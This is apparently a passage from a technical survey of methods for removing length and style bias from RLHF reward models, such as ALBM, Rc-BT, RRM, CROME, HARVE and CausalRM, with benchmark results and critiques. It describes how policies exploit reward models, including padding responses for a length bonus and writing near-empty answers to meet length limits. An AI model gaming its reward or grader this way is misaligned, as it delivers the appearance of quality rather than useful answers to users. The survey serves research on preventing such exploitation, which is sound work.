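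They do show how often each model favors the longer answer. Assuming annotators chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, the rate Singhal and colleagues report for WebGPT, the plain model favors it in about 73%, ODIN in 48% and ALBM in 59%. ALBM is close to the annotators' rate, while ODIN overcorrects and favors longer answers less often than annotators did. Of the three models, ALBM has the correlation with length closest to zero, even though it favors the longer answer in more than half of pairs. This is another case where a correlation fails to detect a preference for longer answers.

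A model could match the annotators' overall rate without distinguishing the prompts that need length from those that don't. For comparison, suppose a developer used the plain model's choice for a random 57% of pairs and ODIN's for the rest. This mixture would match ALBM's failure rate on length-sensitive pairs but fail on about 53% of length-neutral ones, compared with ALBM's 47%. ALBM therefore does better than randomly mixing the two models. It is less clear whether the prompt head is responsible, because Bu and colleagues do not report a version with the same weight for every prompt.

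Bu and colleagues also ran a more direct test of this on SHP, a set of ranked Reddit answers. For forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, they lengthened the chosen response and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured how much accuracy changed. Human ratings correlated with length more strongly in some forums than in others, and ALBM's sensitivity to length matched these differences more closely than the plain model's or ODIN's did. This is some evidence that the weight adapts to the topic, although a forum is a much coarser unit than a prompt.

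ALBM beat ODIN in every accuracy comparison, but it did not always beat the plain model. It was more accurate than the plain model on a subset of the HH dialogues (65.1% to 63.4%) but less accurate on Stack (59.1% to 60.7%). It was also less accurate when the base model was Llama-3-8B (63.3% to 64.5%) or Vicuna-13B (62.9% to 63.3%).

Bu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO. The ALBM policy's responses averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the plain reward model's policy and 198 for the SFT model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the ALBM policy won 37% of comparisons with the plain model's policy, tied 35% and lost 28%. Because its responses were shorter on average, a judge that favored length would have put it at a disadvantage. But the percentages for the two groups of prompts are all even numbers, which suggests that each group had only 50 prompts. If so, the result is 37 wins and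 28 losses in 100 comparisons, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Rc-BT: the same response under two prompts

A reward model can adjust to what a prompt calls for only if its scores depend on the prompt. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that this dependence can be weak. They trained six reward models on OpenAssistant, then replaced every test prompt with the words "empty prompt" or another prompt picked at random. The models still made the same choice in over 85% of pairs. The one built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was correct on 63.0% of pairs with the real prompts and 60.6% with random ones.

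Cai and colleagues tried to teach reward models about requested lengths with LIFT-plus, their extension of an earlier method. It adds a length limit to the prompt and compares a response that meets the limit with one that doesn't. The models learned the limits quickly but gave little weight to content. One trained from Llama-3.1-8B was 91% accurate at picking the response that met the limit but 51% accurate on quality, which is close to guessing.

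Their own method, the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model (Rc-BT), keeps the response fixed and compares two prompts. Each ordinary preference pair supplies two new comparisons. For example, suppose the chosen response has 120 words and the rejected one has 60:

| Response | Prompt that should give the higher score | Prompt that should give the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, 120 words | Original | Original, with a limit of 80 words |
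| Rejected, 60 words | Original, with a limit of 80 words | Original |

The chosen response should lose points for breaking its length limit, and the rejected response should gain points for meeting its limit. Other limits set a minimum instead of a maximum. Cai and colleagues note that building these comparisons requires a word count but no additional language model.

If x₁ is the prompt with the broken limit and x₂ the prompt with the satisfied one, the added loss is

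L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x₁, y⁺) ) − λ log σ( r(x₂, y⁻) − r(x, y⁻) )

where λ sets the weight of the second comparison. The reward model, called Rc-RM, trains on these comparisons together with the original pairs, which still teach it about content.

Both comparisons are necessary. With only the first, a model can lower the loss by giving a lower score to any prompt that contains a limit, without checking the response's length. The Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model's accuracy on length instructions fell from 93% to 34% when Cai and colleagues removed the second comparison, and to 37% when they removed only the first.

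The loss does not directly penalize length bias. If a reward model adds 0.001 points per token to every response, that bonus appears on both sides of each comparison and cancels. The original pairs can still teach the model to add this bonus. Cai and colleagues hypothesize that a model which learns to treat length as something a prompt can request will stop using it as a stand-in for quality, but this has to be tested.

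For the test, GPT-4o rewrote each OpenAssistant test pair twice, once so that the better response was shorter than the other and once so that it was longer. Always picking the longer response would therefore be correct half the time. Volunteers agreed with the labels on 90.5% of a small sample. The table's last column gives accuracy on a second test, which uses two versions of one response and a length limit that only one of them meets.

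| Base model | Quality: plain, ODIN, Rc-RM | Length instructions: plain, Rc-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 59.1%, 56.1%, 69.6% | 52.4%, 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3%, 67.6%, 73.1% | 52.9%, 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6%, 60.9%, 72.4% | 49.0%, 93.3% |

These gains support the hypothesis, and they are large for a method whose loss does not remove a constant length bonus. They shrink when the training data come from a different dataset. When trained on HH and tested on the same rewritten OpenAssistant pairs, Rc-RM led ODIN by 5.1 points with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 0.3 points with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

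The DPO version, Rc-DPO, replaces each reward with β log[π(x, y) / π₀(x, y)]. Ordinary DPO uses the probability of the response given the prompt, but Rc-DPO must use the joint probability of prompt and response because the prompts differ. Training therefore also changes the probability the policy assigns to the prompts.

The next table gives the share of AlpacaEval prompts on which each policy beat its starting model outright, with GPT-4o as the judge, followed by the average response length in words.

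| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | Rc-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (SFT) | 33.5%, 517 | 40.4%, 583 | 45.4%, 208 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.4%, 261 | 34.2%, 235 | 44.6%, 228 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (SFT) | 46.3%, 436 | 49.1%, 466 | 58.1%, 202 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.5%, 248 | 42.6%, 216 | 64.3%, 205 |

Cai and colleagues' instructions to the judge listed conciseness as a criterion, which favors policies that write shorter responses. This could explain part of Rc-DPO's lead in the rows where its responses are less than half as long as the others. It does not explain the lead well for the two Instruct models, where R-DPO's responses were almost as short but won far less often. When the prompt set a maximum length, Rc-DPO's responses stayed within it every time with both Instruct models, while ordinary DPO's did so just under 90% of the time.

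Rc-BT trains a reward model to apply a length limit when the prompt states one and to ignore length otherwise. It therefore doesn't account for questions that need a detailed answer but don't ask for one, whereas ALBM is meant to infer that need.

### What a policy can exploit

A length term that helps the reward model predict preferences can still be a bad target for a policy. In the vaccine example, each extra 100 tokens adds 0.4 points, and the length score has no maximum. With β at 0.1, adding 100 tokens of equal quality multiplies a response's odds under the optimal policy by e⁴, or about 55. People may well prefer 300 tokens to 100 on this question, but that is no reason to expect them to prefer 3,000 to 300. Only a falling quality score or the KL penalty would stop responses from getting longer.

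The length head also rewards token count, whereas Hu and colleagues' results suggest that people want information. Repeating an answer three times would triple its length score but add nothing to H. ALBM's policy did not keep lengthening its responses this way, since they stayed shorter than the plain model's, but Bu and colleagues compared policies at only one point in training. A longer run, or best-of-N with a large N, would be a harder test.

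ALBM's weight depends only on the prompt, so a policy cannot raise it by changing its response. This safeguard is weaker in multi-turn conversations, where the prompt includes the policy's own earlier replies.

Explicit length limits allow a different exploit, because a model can satisfy "180 words or less" by saying almost nothing. Under maximum lengths that averaged 180 words, a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with LIFT-plus wrote responses of about seven words. It met the limit 98.75% of the time but beat its starting model on only 0.25% of prompts. A policy trained with Rc-DPO from the same starting model averaged 119 words and beat that model on 65% of prompts.

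## Teaching the separation with balanced or edited response pairs

Rc-BT makes new comparisons from ordinary preference pairs by changing the prompt. Other methods change the responses instead. They keep a reward model with a single output and choose or construct its training pairs so that length predicts less well whether a response wins.

### Length balancing

The simplest approach is to discard some pairs. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses, in bins of 10 tokens. For example, if pairs whose chosen response was 20 tokens longer outnumbered pairs whose chosen response was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs from the first group until the two groups were the same size.

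The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs and the within-prompt correlation of reward with length. The last column shows results for random pairing, a second data change they tested.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Balanced | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5%, 0.72 | 52.6%, −0.13 | 62.5%, 0.35 |
| Stack | 70.0%, 0.55 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 72.6%, 0.37 |
| RLCD | 80.0%, 0.67 | 73.1%, 0.62 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

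On WebGPT, the balanced reward model did little better than chance, and worse than always picking the longer answer (55.7%). Some loss of accuracy is expected, because the preferred answer in the test pairs is still more often the longer one, and the model no longer relies on length.

Balancing can also overcorrect. Suppose annotators chose the longer response in 66% of pairs, whatever the difference in length. Balancing keeps about half of those pairs and all of the others, which multiplies the odds of the longer response winning by 34/66. If annotators liked length itself, they would have picked the longer of two equally informative responses 66% of the time, and balancing brings this down to 50%, as intended. But if longer responses won because they contained more information, annotators would have picked the longer of two equally informative responses only 50% of the time, and balancing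 brings this down to 34%. A reward model that fits the balanced data then penalizes length. The negative correlations on WebGPT and Stack are consistent with this, though they are small.

On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, even though length no longer predicted the winner in the training data. The model may have learned to reward something else that tends to increase with length in newly sampled responses.

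Reward model accuracy was also a poor predictor of policy results. The balanced Stack model lost eight points of accuracy, but the PPO policy trained with it averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 for ordinary PPO and 203 for the SFT model, and won 57% of simulated comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. On RLCD, the balanced model's policy won only 44%.

### Responses to the wrong prompt

Random pairing adds data instead of removing it. Singhal and colleagues took a response that annotators had rejected and labeled it better than a response they had chosen for a different prompt, so a mediocre answer that fits the prompt can rank above a long, polished one that doesn't. Adding 25% more data this way maintained or improved accuracy and reduced the correlations with length by a third to a half. Results for the policies were mixed. They won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on WebGPT,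 58% on Stack and 44% on RLCD.

RRM, short for robust reward model, applies the idea much more widely. Liu and colleagues distinguish how well a response answers its prompt from artifacts that do not depend on the prompt, such as length, bold text or a stock opening phrase. They shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own two responses and four that belong to other prompts. Three rules then label every pair:

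- If both responses belong to the prompt, the annotators' label stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie, with a target probability of 50%.

Six responses form 15 pairs. One is the original pair, eight compare an on-topic response with an off-topic one, and six compare two off-topic responses and are labeled as ties. For a question about vaccines, a 100-token answer about vaccines beats a 300-token answer about garlic, and two answers about garlic tie regardless of length. The labels require no new annotation, but they are reliable only if even the rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt.

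Most of these pairs are too easy to teach the model much. Liu and colleagues started from 700,000 preference pairs, scored a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model, and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million pairs, including the originals. The chosen response was longer in about 60% of the original pairs and in close to half of the enlarged dataset.

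Both reward models were trained from Gemma-2-9B-it. They read two responses together and predict the winner, instead of scoring each separately. RRM raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. It gained 14 points on Chat Hard, where the shorter response is usually correct, but lost 4 points on reasoning.

The next table gives AlpacaEval results for policies that used each reward model.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate: ordinary, RRM | Raw win rate: ordinary, RRM | Characters: ordinary, RRM |
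|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 36.9%, 47.7% | 50.1%, 53.2% | 3,072, 1,770 |
| Best-of-64 | 40.5%, 62.8% | 57.6%, 63.0% | 2,992, 1,770 |
| DPO | 33.5%, 52.5% | 41.1%, 43.3% | 2,416, 1,723 |

The raw win rates rose even though the responses became much shorter, so the gains do not come entirely from the length adjustment. Most of the benefit came from the pairs with one off-topic response. Without the ties, the DPO policy's length-controlled win rate was still 51.7%. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that comparing responses with random ones from other prompts works well.

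To test an artifact other than length, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added the phrase to some best-of-N candidates. The ordinary reward model picked responses with the phrase more often than RRM did.

Liu and colleagues argue that the new pairs remove any causal effect of artifacts on the label. However, a reward model could satisfy all 14 new labels and still favor the longer of two on-topic responses. For example, it could give every off-topic response a score of 0 and every on-topic response a score of 10 plus 0.001 per token. Only the original pair compares two on-topic responses, and its label has not changed. The shorter responses suggest that training did not simply produce such a model, but nothing in the data rules it out.

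### Changing length or content, one at a time

Comparing two on-topic responses without a difference in length requires editing them. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, do this with GPT-4o-mini, relying on three assumptions:

1. A response can be divided, at least approximately, into content and length, which affect the reward only through the response itself.
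2. An editor can change one of these while preserving the other.
3. When two responses are about equally long, any preference between them reflects the quality of their content.

Kim and colleagues started from the same collection of about 700,000 pairs as Liu and colleagues and sampled 50,000 in which the chosen response was longer. They then made two kinds of edit, about 470,000 of each.

The first kind keeps the content and changes the length. One original reply, about the singer Billy Joel, says he has been active since the 1970s and his albums are among the best-selling ever released. A padded version says "since the decade of the 1970s" and adds "to the public" after "released". The second kind keeps the length and changes the content. In one version of the same reply, his fourth album becomes his fifth, *The Stranger* becomes *Glass Houses*, and the 1970s become the 1980s.

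The next step is to find preferences that flip when a response's length changes. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A to about B's length (A′) and B to about A's length (B′). If the model now prefers B to A′, or B′ to A, its preference has flipped. Kim and colleagues call a pair length-biased if more than half of its edited versions cause a flip. By this rule, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) were length-biased.

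Kim and colleagues turn the flipped comparisons from each biased pair into training data, labeled with the new winner. For example, B now beats A′. They also add comparisons in which an original response beats A″, a version of about the same length with altered content. They retrain on 412,286 comparisons in total.

The 47% is hard to interpret because the reward model that judged the pairs was OpenLLaMA-3B, which the paper elsewhere describes as an unaligned base model. If it was not trained on preferences, its flips are weak evidence of a bias learned from them.

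As with Rc-BT, the new comparisons don't directly penalize an existing length bias, because a per-token bonus nearly cancels when both responses are about the same length. The results partly reflect this. On Chatbot Arena pairs where people preferred a much shorter response, the original reward model was correct 24.9% of the time. Retraining all its weights raised this to 49.3%, but training only a small set of added weights left it at 24.8%.

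A score of 49.3% is close to chance. It shows that the model has lost its strong preference for length, but not that it now judges content instead. The RewardBench results also give little evidence of better judgment, since average accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 72% to 49%, while accuracy on safety rose from 33% to 53%. Every category ended close to chance, though Kim and colleagues describe this as more balanced performance.

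The PPO results are much better. On AlpacaEval, with Llama-2-7B-chat as the reference model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 18.97% with the original reward model to 37.18% with a retrained one. The raw win rate rose from 28.45% to 32.55%, and responses became 45% shorter. The paper's main results and appendix are inconsistent about which of two retrained reward models reached 37.18%, but the other reached 36.06%. Across three runs, the lowest length-controlled win rate with either retrained model was 34.5%, and the highest with the original was 20.3%. With the stronger Llama-3.1-8B as the reference, the rate rose from 7.1% to about 12.5%.

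Surprisingly, reward models that scored so close to chance on RewardBench produced this large an improvement. Brevity alone does not explain it, since a policy trained with the team's version of ODIN wrote equally short responses and did much worse. The retrained reward models may be more accurate on the policy's own responses than on benchmark pairs, but the paper does not test this.

### CROME: editing quality without naming the biases

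*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines edited responses with unrelated prompts. Its method, CROME, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to list the attributes that make an answer to a particular question good, such as factual accuracy or relevance, and does not require a list of the biases to remove. Gemini then rewrites the better answer in a pair to make one attribute worse, and the worse answer to make one attribute better. Each rewrite is compared with its original, and the version with the better attribute is labeled as preferred.

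These pairs could still teach a length bias, because a clearer or more complete answer is often longer. CROME therefore puts the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, as RRM does. If the scores differ by d, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. If the reward model gives the longer answer a bonus regardless of the question, training on the tie reduces that bonus. It doesn't reduce a bonus that applies only to on-topic answers, and neither does RRM.

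Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealized setting, the error from training on edited pairs depends only weakly on the number of irrelevant features. One condition is that changing a quality attribute does not change the irrelevant features. This condition fails for length whenever an added fact makes an answer longer, so the method has to rely on the ties to handle length.

The table gives RewardBench accuracy for ordinary, RRM and CROME reward models trained on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with AI-generated labels. All of them use Gemma-2-9B-it as the base. Results for models that compare two responses directly come first, followed by those for Bradley-Terry models.

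| Reward model | Average: pairwise, Bradley-Terry | Chat Hard: pairwise, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2%, 79.1% | 63.6%, 58.9% |
| RRM | 82.5%, 83.5% | 71.1%, 69.2% |
| CROME | 87.8%, 85.5% | 72.3%, 65.8% |

CROME has the highest averages, but its lead over RRM comes mainly from safety, where it is 11 to 12 points ahead. On Chat Hard, the category that best exposes a preference for long answers, neither method is consistently better. Its lead is therefore better evidence that CROME judges quality well than that it removes more length bias.

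CROME's accuracy also held up better when irrelevant text, odd punctuation or paraphrasing altered the inputs. The pairwise version did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 such changes. In best-of-32 selection, GPT-4 preferred CROME's pick in 44.8% of comparisons and the ordinary reward model's in 21.9%, with the rest tied. None of these results isolates the effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar gap in the 30 mitigation papers they surveyed, none of which reports enough to show that a bias has disappeared rather than moved.

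### What the rewriting model adds

Editing works only if the rewriting model changes what it should and nothing else. Suppose A is better than B because it includes a useful example, which the rewriting model has to drop to shorten A to B's length. The reward model then prefers B to the shortened version, A′. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, this counts as a flip caused by length, and the new label teaches the model that B's content is better than A's.

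In the paper's own examples, one version of the Billy Joel reply adds a remark on his "enduring popularity and influence", although it was meant only to repeat what was already there. Another version, meant to change the content, adds the titles of two hit songs, which arguably makes the reply more informative. Yet the training labels treat the original as better than every version meant to change the content. The dataset has about nine of these comparisons per biased pair, roughly what all five editing techniques would produce for both responses, so it probably includes many elaborations with the wrong label.

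Kim and colleagues used a classifier meant to catch edits that failed to preserve or change the meaning as requested. They trained it on the same edited pairs that it later checked, and labeled each pair by the type of edit they had requested. The classifier could therefore learn to recognize the requested type of edit without learning whether GPT-4o-mini had followed the instruction. It rejected about 1% of the edits or fewer.

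Kim and colleagues also checked length loosely. They sorted responses into five length groups and treated any two in the same group as equally long. One group runs from 204 to 377 tokens, so a response could be over 80% longer than its match.

The rewriting model's style creates another shortcut. GPT-4o-mini's versions of the Billy Joel reply contain phrases such as "You're absolutely correct" and "It's worth noting". In Kim and colleagues' data, the unedited response wins every comparison with a content-altered version, and these comparisons make up about half of the dataset. It also wins when B beats A′, and loses only when B′ beats A. If the flips were evenly divided between those two cases, the unedited response would win about 76% of all training comparisons. A reward model could then get most of the labels right by recognizing GPT-4o-mini's writing, which would predict them better than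 length did on OpenAssistant.

CROME's design reduces this problem because the edited answer wins when Gemini has improved it and loses when Gemini has made it worse. With equal numbers of improved and worsened answers, the rewriter's style would have no overall link to the label, but CROME then filters the pairs, which could upset that balance. Srivastava and colleagues also tried paraphrasing an answer and labeling the two versions a tie. They warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change the content, and they got better RewardBench results from unrelated questions, which require no further rewriting.

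RATE deals with the same problem in measurement by comparing two rewrites instead of a rewrite and an original. Training pairs could follow the same principle if GPT-4o-mini also rewrote B, without changing its length, before the comparison with A′. Both responses would then have GPT-4o-mini's style, so style would be a less useful clue, but this would not restore an example that A′ had lost.

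## Separating style features beyond length

A program can count the tokens in a response, but it can't measure flattery or misplaced confidence as exactly. This is a problem for methods that need the property they remove to be specified in advance. ODIN needs a token count, and Fein and colleagues' projection needs pairs of concise and padded answers. CROME doesn't need a list of biases, but it relies on a language model to list what makes each answer good.

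Other methods for separating style from quality differ in how much the developer must specify in advance. Some need human ratings of every attribute, some need a few examples of the problem, and some need neither. Listing the features gives the developer control over what to remove, but a policy can still exploit any feature not on the list.

### Ratings for every attribute

The most explicit approach is to have people rate each attribute separately. In HelpSteer, a dataset that NVIDIA released in 2023, annotators score each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Verbosity here means the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for. This differs from token count, because a 300-token response can be verbose for one question and brief for another.

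ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model built on Llama 3 8B, learns from such ratings to predict 19 separate scores, including HelpSteer's five. Many of these scores tend to be higher for verbose responses, so ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · v

Here v is the verbosity score. The developers set each λᵢ so that r′ᵢ has no rank correlation with v over a reference dataset. A small network then reads the prompt and gives each score a weight gᵢ(x). The final reward is the weighted sum:

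R = Σ gᵢ(x) · rᵢ − (Σ gᵢ(x) · λᵢ) · v

The total penalty on verbosity therefore depends on the prompt. If λ is 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.1 for correctness, the penalty is eight times as large when all the weight is on helpfulness as when it is all on correctness. But each λᵢ comes from a correlation over a whole dataset, so ArmoRM can overcorrect, just as a length penalty can.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ArmoRM's accuracy on RewardBench is 90.8% overall and 76.8% on Chat Hard. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional reward model of the same size, scores 88.4% on Chat Hard. The two models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the subtraction, but it shows that a reward model can do well on Chat Hard without it.

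### Equal rewards at every value of an attribute

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, need only the value of an attribute for each response, such as its length or whether it opens by agreeing with the user. They sort responses into bins by that value and penalize differences between the bins' reward distributions:

L = L_BT + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss, P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m, and the sum runs over pairs of bins. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest difference between two distributions in the average of any function from a chosen family. With a suitable family, it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

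This penalty can detect patterns that a correlation misses. In the earlier batch of four responses, with quality scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1 in order of length, the penalty is positive if each length has its own bin. But with only two bins, split at 250 tokens, each bin contains one 0 and one 1, so the penalty is zero. The choice of bins matters less for a feature that is either present or absent, because two bins cover every case.

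The goal is counterfactual invariance, where a response's reward would stay the same if only the named attribute changed. Wang and colleagues consider suitable edited responses too hard to obtain, so they instead require the reward to be statistically independent of the attribute. They acknowledge that independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. If a model rewards longer responses on half the prompts and shorter ones on the other half, the two effects can cancel out and leave the penalty at zero, as with within-prompt correlation.

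Making rewards independent of length can also remove real differences in quality. Suppose every pair has one long and one short response, annotators choose the long one 66% of the time, and their choices are always right. A perfect reward model that gives 1 to every chosen response and 0 to every rejected one would average 0.66 for long responses and 0.34 for short ones, and the penalty would push these averages together. Wang and colleagues also test a conditional version, which compares bins separately among chosen responses and among rejected ones. This version would not penalize the perfect reward model, because all chosen responses score 1 and all rejected ones score 0, whatever their length.

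### Neurons linked to five features

Retraining a reward model to fix a newly discovered bias is expensive. Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM, instead changes the activations of selected neurons when the model scores a response. It covers the five features from their split-accuracy tests, including length and exclamation marks.

They use 500 RewardBench examples to compute the rank correlation between each neuron's activation at the last token and the amount of each feature. For each feature, they select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations and fix them at their median activation. The aim is to compare two responses as if they had the same amount of each feature. The selected neurons make up less than 2% of the total and are mostly in the early layers.

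The table gives results for FsfairX, which had the largest length bias in the earlier comparison. The middle columns give RewardBench accuracy when the better response has less of the feature. The fixed penalty is 0.001 per character, and "calibration" refers to the curve that Huang and colleagues fitted.

| Correction | Shorter | Fewer paragraph breaks | Fewer exclamation marks | RM-Bench: easy, hard |
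|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 75.6% | 71.1% | 88.4%, 49.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 85.1% | 86.6% | 77.3% | 82.4%, 59.6% |
| Calibration | 86.0% | 87.0% | 78.4% | 59.6%, 80.1% |
| CIRM | 78.0% | 74.9% | 72.2% | 89.0%, 49.0% |

CIRM barely changed FsfairX. The two length corrections did more to correct for paragraph breaks and exclamation marks than the method that targets them directly, probably because longer responses tend to have more of both. On RM-Bench, though, calibration overcorrected and made FsfairX favor plain answers.

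Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that CIRM avoids such trade-offs, but on FsfairX it does so mostly because it changes very little. Their search for the best settings selected about 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons, less than 0.1%. For GRM, a smaller reward model, it selected about 21,000 of 1.2 million. The gap between GRM's easy and hard scores narrowed only from 41.0 to 38.6 points.

The policy results are somewhat better. For Llama-3-8B policies trained with DPO on GRM's choices, CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9% and the raw win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%. The fixed penalty raised the length-controlled rate more, to 44.5%, but lowered the raw rate to 40.2%.

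### Directions found from a reward model's mistakes

A developer may recognize a bad response without being able to count what is wrong with it. For such cases, HARVE needs only pairs of good and flawed responses. Its benchmark includes the earlier test on missing caveats. For the benchmark's legal and policy part, two lawyers wrote or revised questions and good responses. GPT-5-mini then added one flaw to each response, such as an unsupported appeal to authority, while preserving its length and structure. Law students reviewed the results.

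For each type of flaw it targets, HARVE uses only the pairs in which the reward model scored the flawed response higher. It averages the difference in activations, flawed minus good, and rescales the result to get a direction v. With several types of flaw, it combines their directions into a subspace. If P is the projection onto that subspace and w is the reward head's weight vector, the edited weights are

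w′ = w − α · P · w

With one direction and α = 1, HARVE gives the same scores as Fein and colleagues' projection, because removing the direction from the weights has the same effect as removing it from the activations. The reward model scored the flawed response higher in every pair used to compute v, so w · v must be positive. The edit multiplies this value by (1 − α), so at α = 1 the reward no longer depends on that direction. Liu and colleagues selected α values between 1.10 and 2.50 for their eight reward models, so each edited model penalizes the directions it used to reward.

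On held-out pairs with the targeted flaws, accuracy rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 7.4 points for the stronger of two fine-tuning baselines. In Liu and colleagues' results, accuracy on other flaws fell for three of the eight models, by 0.4 to 1.9 points, although they write that it rose for all eight. On the hard split of RM-Bench, the average gain was 5.3 points, almost half of it from one model, RM-Mistral. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B improved from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on mathematics.

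Liu and colleagues also tested whether these directions simply represent style. They estimated a style direction by comparing the activations of the longest and shortest good responses. Its average cosine similarity with the flaw directions was 0.40, a moderate overlap. Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, removing only the rest of each flaw direction raised it by 5.3, and removing the complete flaw directions raised it by 16.7. So the flaws seem to involve more than a general preference for elaborate writing. However, the longest and shortest responses answer different questions, so the style direction may partly represent subject matter. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with any of the edited reward models.

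### CausalRM: a split with no named features

CausalRM needs neither a list of features nor examples of flaws. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide a reward model's internal features into two parts. The causal part should contain what makes a response better, and the non-causal part should contain everything else, such as length and flattery. The method works as follows:

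1. **Features.** A language model, the backbone, reads the prompt and response and produces a feature vector h.
2. **Two parts.** An encoder turns h into a causal vector z_c with 128 numbers and a non-causal vector z_nc with 512. It outputs a mean and a variance for each number, then draws a random value from that normal distribution.
3. **Reward.** A linear head computes the reward from z_c alone.
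4. **Reconstruction.** A decoder tries to rebuild h from both vectors together, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.
5. **Adversary.** A second linear head tries to predict the annotators' choices from z_nc alone.

A gradient reversal layer sits between z_nc and the adversary. It leaves z_nc unchanged in the forward pass but flips the sign of the adversary's gradient in the backward pass. Training therefore updates the adversary to improve its predictions, and the encoder and backbone to make those predictions worse. If this works perfectly, z_nc contains no information that helps the adversary, and the adversary's loss stays at 0.69, the loss it would get by guessing.

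Apart from the adversary, the whole model trains to minimize

L = L_pref + 0.001 · KL_c + 0.001 · KL_nc + 0.001 · L_rec − 0.05 · L_adv

L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss on the reward, L_rec is the squared reconstruction error, and L_adv is the adversary's own Bradley-Terry loss. The two KL terms measure how far each part's distribution for a response is from a standard normal. Because the standard normal is the same for every response, the KL terms penalize storing information about a particular one. After training, the reward head uses the mean of z_c instead of a random draw, so scores are repeatable.

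### Accuracy and policy results

Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM on mathematics and the HH dialogues, using 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. They compared it with an ordinary reward model and with GoalRM and InfoRM. GoalRM adds a training loss that helps its features distinguish good responses from bad ones. InfoRM compresses its features without separating out a non-causal part.

Each cell below gives the average on test data from the same source as the training data, then the average on other datasets. The last column shows the share of problems a policy answered correctly after PPO with each reward model. Without PPO, the shares were 66.9% and 80.0%.

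| Reward model | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, dialogue | Policy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9%, 83.0% | 70.6%, 59.7% | 67.8%, 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3%, 82.2% | 71.1%, 60.7% | 72.5%, 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1%, 82.5% | 70.8%, 59.8% | 48.0%, 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1%, 85.6% | 72.3%, 62.3% | 74.0%, 89.6% |

CausalRM has the highest average in every column. It leads GoalRM by only 1.5 and 1.1 points in the policy results, so most of the gain over an ordinary reward model does not require splitting the features. InfoRM's policy did badly largely because it learned to write incomplete solutions that lacked the required final-answer format.

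Another language model, Qwen3-Max, judged the dialogue responses. On HH prompts, the CausalRM policy won 54.8% of comparisons against the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 12.1%, with the rest tied. Against GoalRM's policy, it won 42.3% and lost 16.1%. The CausalRM policy also did better overall under two other judge models.

A further test supports the idea that CausalRM bases its scores on the right features. Yang and colleagues changed only the final answer in mathematics solutions. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, CausalRM's score fell 86.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary reward model. When they replaced a wrong answer with a correct one, CausalRM's score rose 86.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the ordinary model.

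### The length and flattery tests

Yang and colleagues grouped preferred mathematics solutions by number of tokens and computed the average normalized reward for each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for Wang and colleagues' penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. CausalRM's scores therefore varied least with length, even though the other two methods explicitly target length.

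However, this test has little to do with reward models that favor long answers, because the baselines gave lower scores to longer solutions. ODIN's length head can't represent that preference. The groups also mix different problems, so the lower scores may reflect harder problems rather than length. A more direct test would be to pad one solution and measure how its score changes, as Yang and colleagues did with the final answer.

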